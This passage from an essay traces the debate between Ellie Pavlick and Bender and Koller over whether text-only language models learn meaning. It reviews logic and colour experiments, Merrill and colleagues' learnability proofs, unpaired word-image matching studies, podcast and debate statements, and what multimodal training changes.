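### AND, OR and cooking videos

In a 2021 study with Yun and Sun, Pavlick trained comparable models with and without visual input and found no measurable difference between them. She doesn't use this result to defend text-only models. To give both models the same language, the team had to restrict the data to cooking videos, and they may have combined words and images badly. A fair comparison would also require knowing the right way to ground a model, which she says nobody knows.

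The other study is more of a problem for her argument. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained small models on sentences of formal logic, where the meaning of a sentence is just the conditions under which it is true. They gave AND, OR and NOT five synonyms each, then checked whether a model's vectors for the five AND synonyms were closer to one another than to the vectors for the OR synonyms.

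What text-only models can learn about meaning depends on whether the text reflects it. The experiments used four corpora of sentences in formal logic. The first contained random grammatical sentences, which give a model no way to tell AND from OR because the grammar treats them alike. The second left out sentences that could never be true, so "P and not P" never appeared but "P or not P" did, which gives a model a faint clue to the difference. In the third, each sentence was the shortest that could distinguish some situations from others. The fourth stated after each sentence which of its variables were true and which were false.

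Nearly all the models distinguished NOT, which applies to one sentence, from AND and OR, which each join two. Only one of the sixteen combinations of model and corpus, a small transformer trained on the fourth corpus, distinguished AND from OR perfectly. The others did so partially or not at all. Some of the models trained only on sentences that could be true still produced contradictions.

The largest of these models had about 545,000 parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The researchers also looked only at the vectors for single symbols, so the distinction might have existed deeper in the network. Still, the result suggests that text can contain a clue to meaning that a model fails to use. In her 2023 paper, Pavlick cites the study among examples of neural networks failing at logic, and cautions that such failures mean little until researchers know what representations produced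 them. But Traylor and colleagues did examine the representations, so by Pavlick's standard their study deserves more weight than a low test score alone.

### What Merrill and colleagues proved

Experiments on particular models can't show what every possible learner could get from text, but a proof might. Pavlick discusses one candidate, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* by Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021). She describes it as a proof that an ungrounded model and a formal representation of meaning can never be isomorphic, and objects that it treats meaning as reference. The paper does assign each expression a referent, but its result is narrower than her summary suggests.

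They start from the unit tests that complicate Bender and Koller's Java example. They imagine a learner that can check whether two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a context κ. The check returns 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ and 0 otherwise, where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in κ. This is meant as a best case for what could be learned from text. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many checks on each expression, it can represent the expressions well enough to determine whether any two have the same value in any context.

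The first theorem shows that a text-only learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one equal to e, and uses that string's position in the list. Expressions with the same value therefore always get the same representation.

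The second theorem concerns a specially built family of programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner tests n = 3, 10 and 500 and is told each time that "n < M" matches "True". M could be infinite, or it could be 501, in which case the two expressions differ once n reaches 501. The same doubt remains however large the numbers tested, so no finite list of tests can establish that the expressions always match.

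Merrill and colleagues state that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect them to be harder. Their standard also allows no errors, and they suggest that a more tolerant one would come closer to competence. The difficulty isn't specific to text, because a learner who could run the programs but not look up M would also see only finitely many results. Patel and Pavlick had cited the same paper in 2022 to support the possibility that text-only concepts are isomorphic to grounded ones, and each citation fits one of the two theorems.

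### Where the link to the world comes from

With no proof either way, Pavlick's case rests mainly on the colour and picture studies, and Bender and Koller could accept all of those results. They already grant that neural networks capture a weak reflection of meaning, and their thesis does not cover models that receive grounding data. Merullo and colleagues trained their map on about three million captioned pictures, which are grounding data. The map for BEIT alone had over four million adjustable weights. The map could not have produced the results by itself, since the random encoder performed very poorly, but it learned from the captions which pictures went with which words.

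The colour study is open to objection whether its RGB codes count as text or as a stand-in for the world. An RGB code is a string of digits, so it is form by Bender and Koller's definition, and on that reading GPT-3 only connected text with more text. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a rough sense of which numbers are close, which a model can pick up from text, may be enough for the task. If the codes do stand in for the world, then the 63 examples in the prompt were grounding data.

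Pavlick can reply that 63 examples would be useless to a model that knew nothing about colour. She compares GPT-3 to someone lost in the woods who, once shown north and east, can point to south and west. This supports only the conclusion that text can teach most of the structure and leave a little for grounding to add, which is weaker than the conclusion she wants. That little matters, because GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated world, where red had the wrong code. What it had learned from text therefore fitted both worlds, and only the examples showed which one it was in. A structure that fits several worlds equally well lacks an interpretation, as Bender and Koller say neural representations do.

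### Matching without pairs

The objection would be much weaker if a system could find the right match with no examples. Bender and Koller named a similar case as a possible counterexample: translation systems that learn without any translated sentences. But translation connects form to form, so even a perfect translation would not show how either language connects to the world.

Pictures make a better test, and researchers have since tried a simple version of Bender and Koller's photo example, in which nothing links the text to the photographs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched words to groups of pictures without any paired data. Their method looks for the matching that makes similarities between words agree best with similarities between pictures. If "cat" and "dog" are close and "truck" is far from both,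 the group of pictures least like the other two is probably the trucks. Telling the cats from the dogs takes more comparisons, such as how similar each animal is to a deer or a horse.

Ten categories can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. In this small test, Schnaus and colleagues got up to 100% of the matches right. A version of their method that could handle larger problems sorted a standard set of photographs into ten categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

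This is better evidence for Pavlick than the earlier studies because it doesn't use captions or examples to show which word goes with which picture. It suggests that the relations between words can carry information about what the words refer to, at least when those relations are uneven enough that only one matching fits well. The task is still far from Bender and Koller's question about how many dogs are jumping. Someone also had to choose ten categories that appear in both the words and the pictures, and if the image model was trained with category labels, it already contained some linguistic information, as NFRN50 did. The language model also never receives any images. A separate procedure matches words to pictures by comparing the language model with the image model.

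Another study in the review addresses how many word-image pairs a learner needs to know in order to match new ones. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner a set of known pairs, then two new words and two new images to match. It chose correctly about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. They built the word vectors and the image vectors with versions of the same method, which may account for some of the agreement between them.

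Ramidi and Scharp think the evidence as a whole suggests that text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure. They reject the further claim that this structure belongs to reality at its most basic level. It might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. If it comes from the algorithms, it reveals little about meaning, and Pavlick can't use it as evidence. The other two explanations don't weaken her argument, because she wants to know whether language models resemble humans, who all share that way of processing information and those conditions.

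## Where was the exchange left?

Neither Bender nor Koller seems to have published a direct reply to Pavlick's 2023 paper. Each side has continued to state its position separately, in interviews, lectures and books, while the language models they were arguing about changed. Pavlick has spoken about the question most often, and her view has changed more than one would guess from the paper.

### Touch, smell and the right causal structure

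In Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), the linguist Christopher Potts asked Pavlick whether understanding could involve anything beyond the right behaviour and the right internal causal model. She said she didn't know, but as an empiricist she was inclined to say no. The only further ingredient she could think of was some kind of soul.

Pavlick's answer depended on researchers having a complete causal model of what people do when they understand, and then showing that a neural network does the same, which nobody can yet do. She compared this to the problem psychologists face when they ask whether crows have a concept of negation, and expected similar disagreements over what counts as negation in a network.

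Meanwhile, her lab was working on a smaller question, how to tell whether a model has a single concept. The study used images, but Pavlick explained its criteria with nouns. To have the concept of a noun, a model has to handle nouns correctly, and researchers have to be able to read from its internal state that a word is a noun. The same part of the network also has to represent "cat" as a noun in one sentence and "dog" as a noun in another. Disabling that part has to change what the model does, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

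Potts also asked whether a model trained on detailed digital records of odours could learn to smell without a nose. Pavlick thought it could. Somebody might object that the model has no experience of smelling, but people can't verify that experience in one another either.

Earlier in the interview, she had been less willing to say that a model could do without a body. One of her students had trained a model to predict where simulated objects would move next, using only their position, rotation and velocity. The lab then checked whether the model's internal states distinguished about twenty verbs. The training helped separate "roll" from "slide", but "drop" and "fall" were hard to tell apart. Roboticists suggested that the distinction might be hard for an agent that has never felt itself hold something and let go. Pavlick agreed that touch seemed important for some of these concepts.

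The two answers are easier to reconcile than they look, because in both the model learns from recordings of the world, and they differ only on which recordings it needs. Neither involves a text-only model. Such a model might even find "drop" and "fall" easier to separate, since English grammar lets "drop" take an object, as in "she dropped the cup", but not "fall".

### Two statements in one week

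In *BI 163 Ellie Pavlick*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast released on 20 March 2023, Pavlick said that about five years earlier she would have called embodied interaction "the missing ingredient", and that it was one of the things she had most wanted to work on when she joined Brown. Her opinion had since changed a lot, though she described herself as unsure rather than a convert. She now thought a model might learn from text roughly the same structure that a grounded learner has, and be connected to the world afterwards. She considered whether this happens to be more an empirical question than a philosophical one.

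Pavlick added that an image model trained without language hadn't distinguished rabbits from squirrels. If people are similar, some distinctions that seem to come from looking at the world may come partly from having words for them. That would complicate the usual view that a child first forms a concept and then attaches a word to it.

The interviewer asked whether people, too, just predict the next word. Pavlick replied that people have goals and intents when they speak, and that researchers should find out whether a language model has an internal state that plays a similar role. These goals and intents resemble what Bender and Koller call communicative intent, but Pavlick treats intent as something to look for inside a model rather than as part of the definition of meaning.

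Pavlick guessed that researchers would need five to ten years to understand the models well enough to say whether they work as people do. Until then, she said, confident answers either way were just opinion.

Four days later she took part in a public debate held by New York University's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued for "Yes". Pavlick was on the "No" side, with the philosopher David Chalmers and the psychologist Gary Lupyan. Being on that side is consistent with being unsure, because someone can deny that a model needs senses without claiming that any existing model understands.

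The debate's question also differed slightly from Bender and Koller's. They require a link between words and communicative intents for meaning, and the senses are only one possible source of that link. In his slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) nevertheless presented Bender and Koller as holding that language models lack sensory grounding and don't have meaning or understanding.

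Chalmers argued from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm that he exists. Others have added that he could think about mathematics and form hypotheses about an outside world. Chalmers concluded that thinking in general doesn't require senses, although fully understanding redness, or how to ride a bicycle, does. His answer to whether current language models understand was "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

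The floating man is a good counterexample to the claim that all thought begins in sensation. The example is much less useful for language models, because Avicenna assumes the man has a human mind from the start, and the two sides disagree partly about whether text prediction can produce anything like one.

### A change of question

By April 2024 Pavlick's lab had adopted a working definition of meaning that involves concepts, as she explained in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* Under this definition, to mean apple by "apple", a system needs something inside it that represents apples and helps cause what it says. She acknowledged that not everyone shares this commitment. She had avoided choosing between theories of meaning in her 2023 paper, so this definition brings her closer to conceptual role semantics.

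Pavlick went further when she discussed the rotated-colour study. She said that which name goes with which colour is arbitrary, and that what matters is how the colours relate to one another. Bender and Koller could reply that this dismisses what they are asking about. Because the pairing is arbitrary, learners can't deduce it and have to get it from somewhere.

Her best example of a concept inside a model was a single vector for finding capital cities. When researchers add it to a question about France, the model outputs "Paris", and when they add it to a question about Poland, the model outputs "Warsaw". One component does the same job for different countries, as her 2022 criteria require. This is good evidence that the model has a general procedure rather than a separately memorised answer for each country. But the procedure leads from one name to another, and the octopus could have learned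 that much if A and B had ever talked about capitals.

In June 2024, Pavlick gave a talk at UQAM in Montreal called *Symbols and Grounding in LLMs*, nearly the same title as her paper. In the abstract, she said she would look "under the hood", focusing particularly on whether models can represent abstract operations that don't depend on content. The capital-city vector is a simple example.

In the Quanta interview, Pavlick also criticised people who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others. She thought they feared that the public would credit the models with too much intelligence, and she agreed that this happens. But she called the response "a bit of a disservice", because researchers had found something new that deserved close study. She said that people who ask whether a model has meaning, yes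 or no, are "routing the conversation to the wrong thing". In her view, a precise account of how the model produces its behaviour would make it unimportant whether the word "meaning" is used.

In May 2025, Pavlick said in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* that she still hadn't picked a side. She conceded that language models lack the intangible quality people have in mind when they ask about understanding. But she suspected that part of what people mean by "really understand" is being human, and she expected the word to break up into several smaller concepts that scientists could define. She said the models already qualify as thinking under some of those concepts.

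Pavlick also objected to the argument that a language model can't think because it is "just math", since anyone who believes that the human mind is computational would have to dismiss human thought on the same grounds. She does believe that the mind is computational, but admitted that her belief was "based on nothing" and amounted to a personality trait. Her 2022 answer to Potts depends on the same belief, because someone who doubts that minds are computational has no reason to accept that the right causal structure would be enough.

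Pavlick's latest widely quoted remarks are about how people react to language models. In *What Is Claude?*, published in the New Yorker in February 2026, Lewis-Kraus reported that she divides the public into "fanboys", who think the models are intelligent, and "curmudgeons", who think there is nothing there. Pavlick recommends a third reaction, "to not know". Lewis-Kraus's example of the curmudgeons is *The AI Con*, a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna that calls language models "mathy maths". He, not Pavlick, appears to have chosen that example.

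Before the 2023 paper, then, Pavlick had already made her large change of mind, which was to stop believing that a model needs a body to learn meaning. She has since become less interested in whether models have meaning at all. Since at least 2022, she has consistently held that the evidence has to come from inside the model.

### Bender and Koller since 2020

Bender still holds the original conclusion and has broadened her criticism. The parrots paper began when Gebru, then at Google, asked her whether anyone had written about the dangers of ever larger language models. It covered meaning as well as the harms of scale, and it divided the field. The researcher Kalika Bali, who agreed with some of its points, told Quanta Magazine that she disliked how the whole community had taken sides for or against it.

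In 2023 Bender offered a new thought experiment, which she has used in lectures. In her slides, a person who knows no Thai is in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and Thai food but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or text in another language. Bender considers ways the person might try to learn Thai, such as looking for a book that is obviously a translation of one they know well, or guessing that short sequences that recur everywhere are grammatical words. She concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

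This improves on the octopus in that the learner is an ordinary adult who already has a language and knows what coconuts are, so nobody can blame the failure on a lack of intelligence or concepts. But it also lets Pavlick reply that the reader could try to work out how thousands of Thai words relate to one another, then look for the same pattern among their own concepts, much as researchers have matched words to groups of pictures without paired examples. Bender would rightly say that the reader's concepts are outside information, but the pattern would have come from the Thai books.

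The slides also state that "language models are trained with just form". That is true of the text-only models in the 2020 paper but not of a chatbot also trained on people's judgements of its answers, at least by Bender and Koller's standard, since they excluded such data from their thesis.

In her best-known recent statement, from the 2025 oral history, Bender told Quanta Magazine that she had seen an enormous shift towards chatbots and other "synthetic text-extruding machines", and that she believed it to be "a dead end". That view doesn't follow from the octopus argument alone. Someone could accept that text-only models never learn meaning and still find them useful, or think that they do learn meaning and still regard chatbots as a poor direction for research.

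Koller has said much less. His group's page at Saarland University, with news up to May 2026, still refers readers to the octopus paper for "critical and constructive thoughts" on learning meaning from text. The group now studies how language models reason, plan and use tools, and Koller spoke about language models and problem solving at the AI Action Summit in February 2025. His interests have clearly diverged from Bender's, but he doesn't appear to have withdrawn the 2020 thesis, and working with language models doesn't contradict it.

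Others have continued the argument on both sides. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus argument is most persuasive to readers who assume that only causal or informational contact can connect a representation to the world. A match in structure, like the one Pavlick looks for, might also connect them. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (August 2026) again argues for a limit on what can be learned from text.

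Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, come closer to Pavlick's concerns. They argue that discoveries about how language models work internally make it increasingly hard to call them mere imitators, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. This is a problem for Pavlick's hope that a good enough description of the mechanism would make the word "understanding" unimportant, because two researchers could agree on every detail of the capital-city vector and still disagree about whether it amounts to knowing anything about Paris.

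### What better models change

A good chatbot can now answer the bear question that GPT-2 failed in 2020. Current models are also good at inferring what a speaker wants to convey from what a sentence means, a kind of inference that is central to Bender and Koller's account. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook that still teaches the octopus test, they can recognise faint praise. If punctuality is the only thing a speaker compliments in a co-worker, the models can tell that the speaker may have a low opinion of that person.

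These successes are little evidence about text-only training, because most of today's leading systems learn from more than text. Many train on images, which were absent from the question about jumping dogs. Many also learn from the results of running code, which were absent from the Java example, and from human feedback, which the octopus didn't have while he was only listening. Developers have supplied much of what Bender and Koller said was missing, so the improvement is at least compatible with their argument.

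The additions may not have caused the improvement. In his 2023 slides, Chalmers noted that models with images sometimes had a small advantage over text-only models on text-only tasks and sometimes had none, although many people had expected them to be better at reasoning. GPT-3, which in its original form had learned only to predict text, also counts against Bender and Koller's expectation that a text-only learner would stay helpless outside small talk. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2's commonsense knowledge had been "near zero", while GPT-3's was about two-thirds good. That is one researcher's summary and not a controlled comparison.

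A fairer version of the bear test would use a large modern model trained only on predicting text, with no images or feedback, but a good answer would still be hard to interpret. The octopus had only the messages of two people, neither of whom had mentioned fighting a bear, whereas the model would have learned from web text, which includes advice from people who have met one. Bender and Koller could say that the model had adapted somebody else's answer. Pavlick wouldn't accept the answer as proof of understanding either, because by her standard researchers would first need to know how the model produced it.
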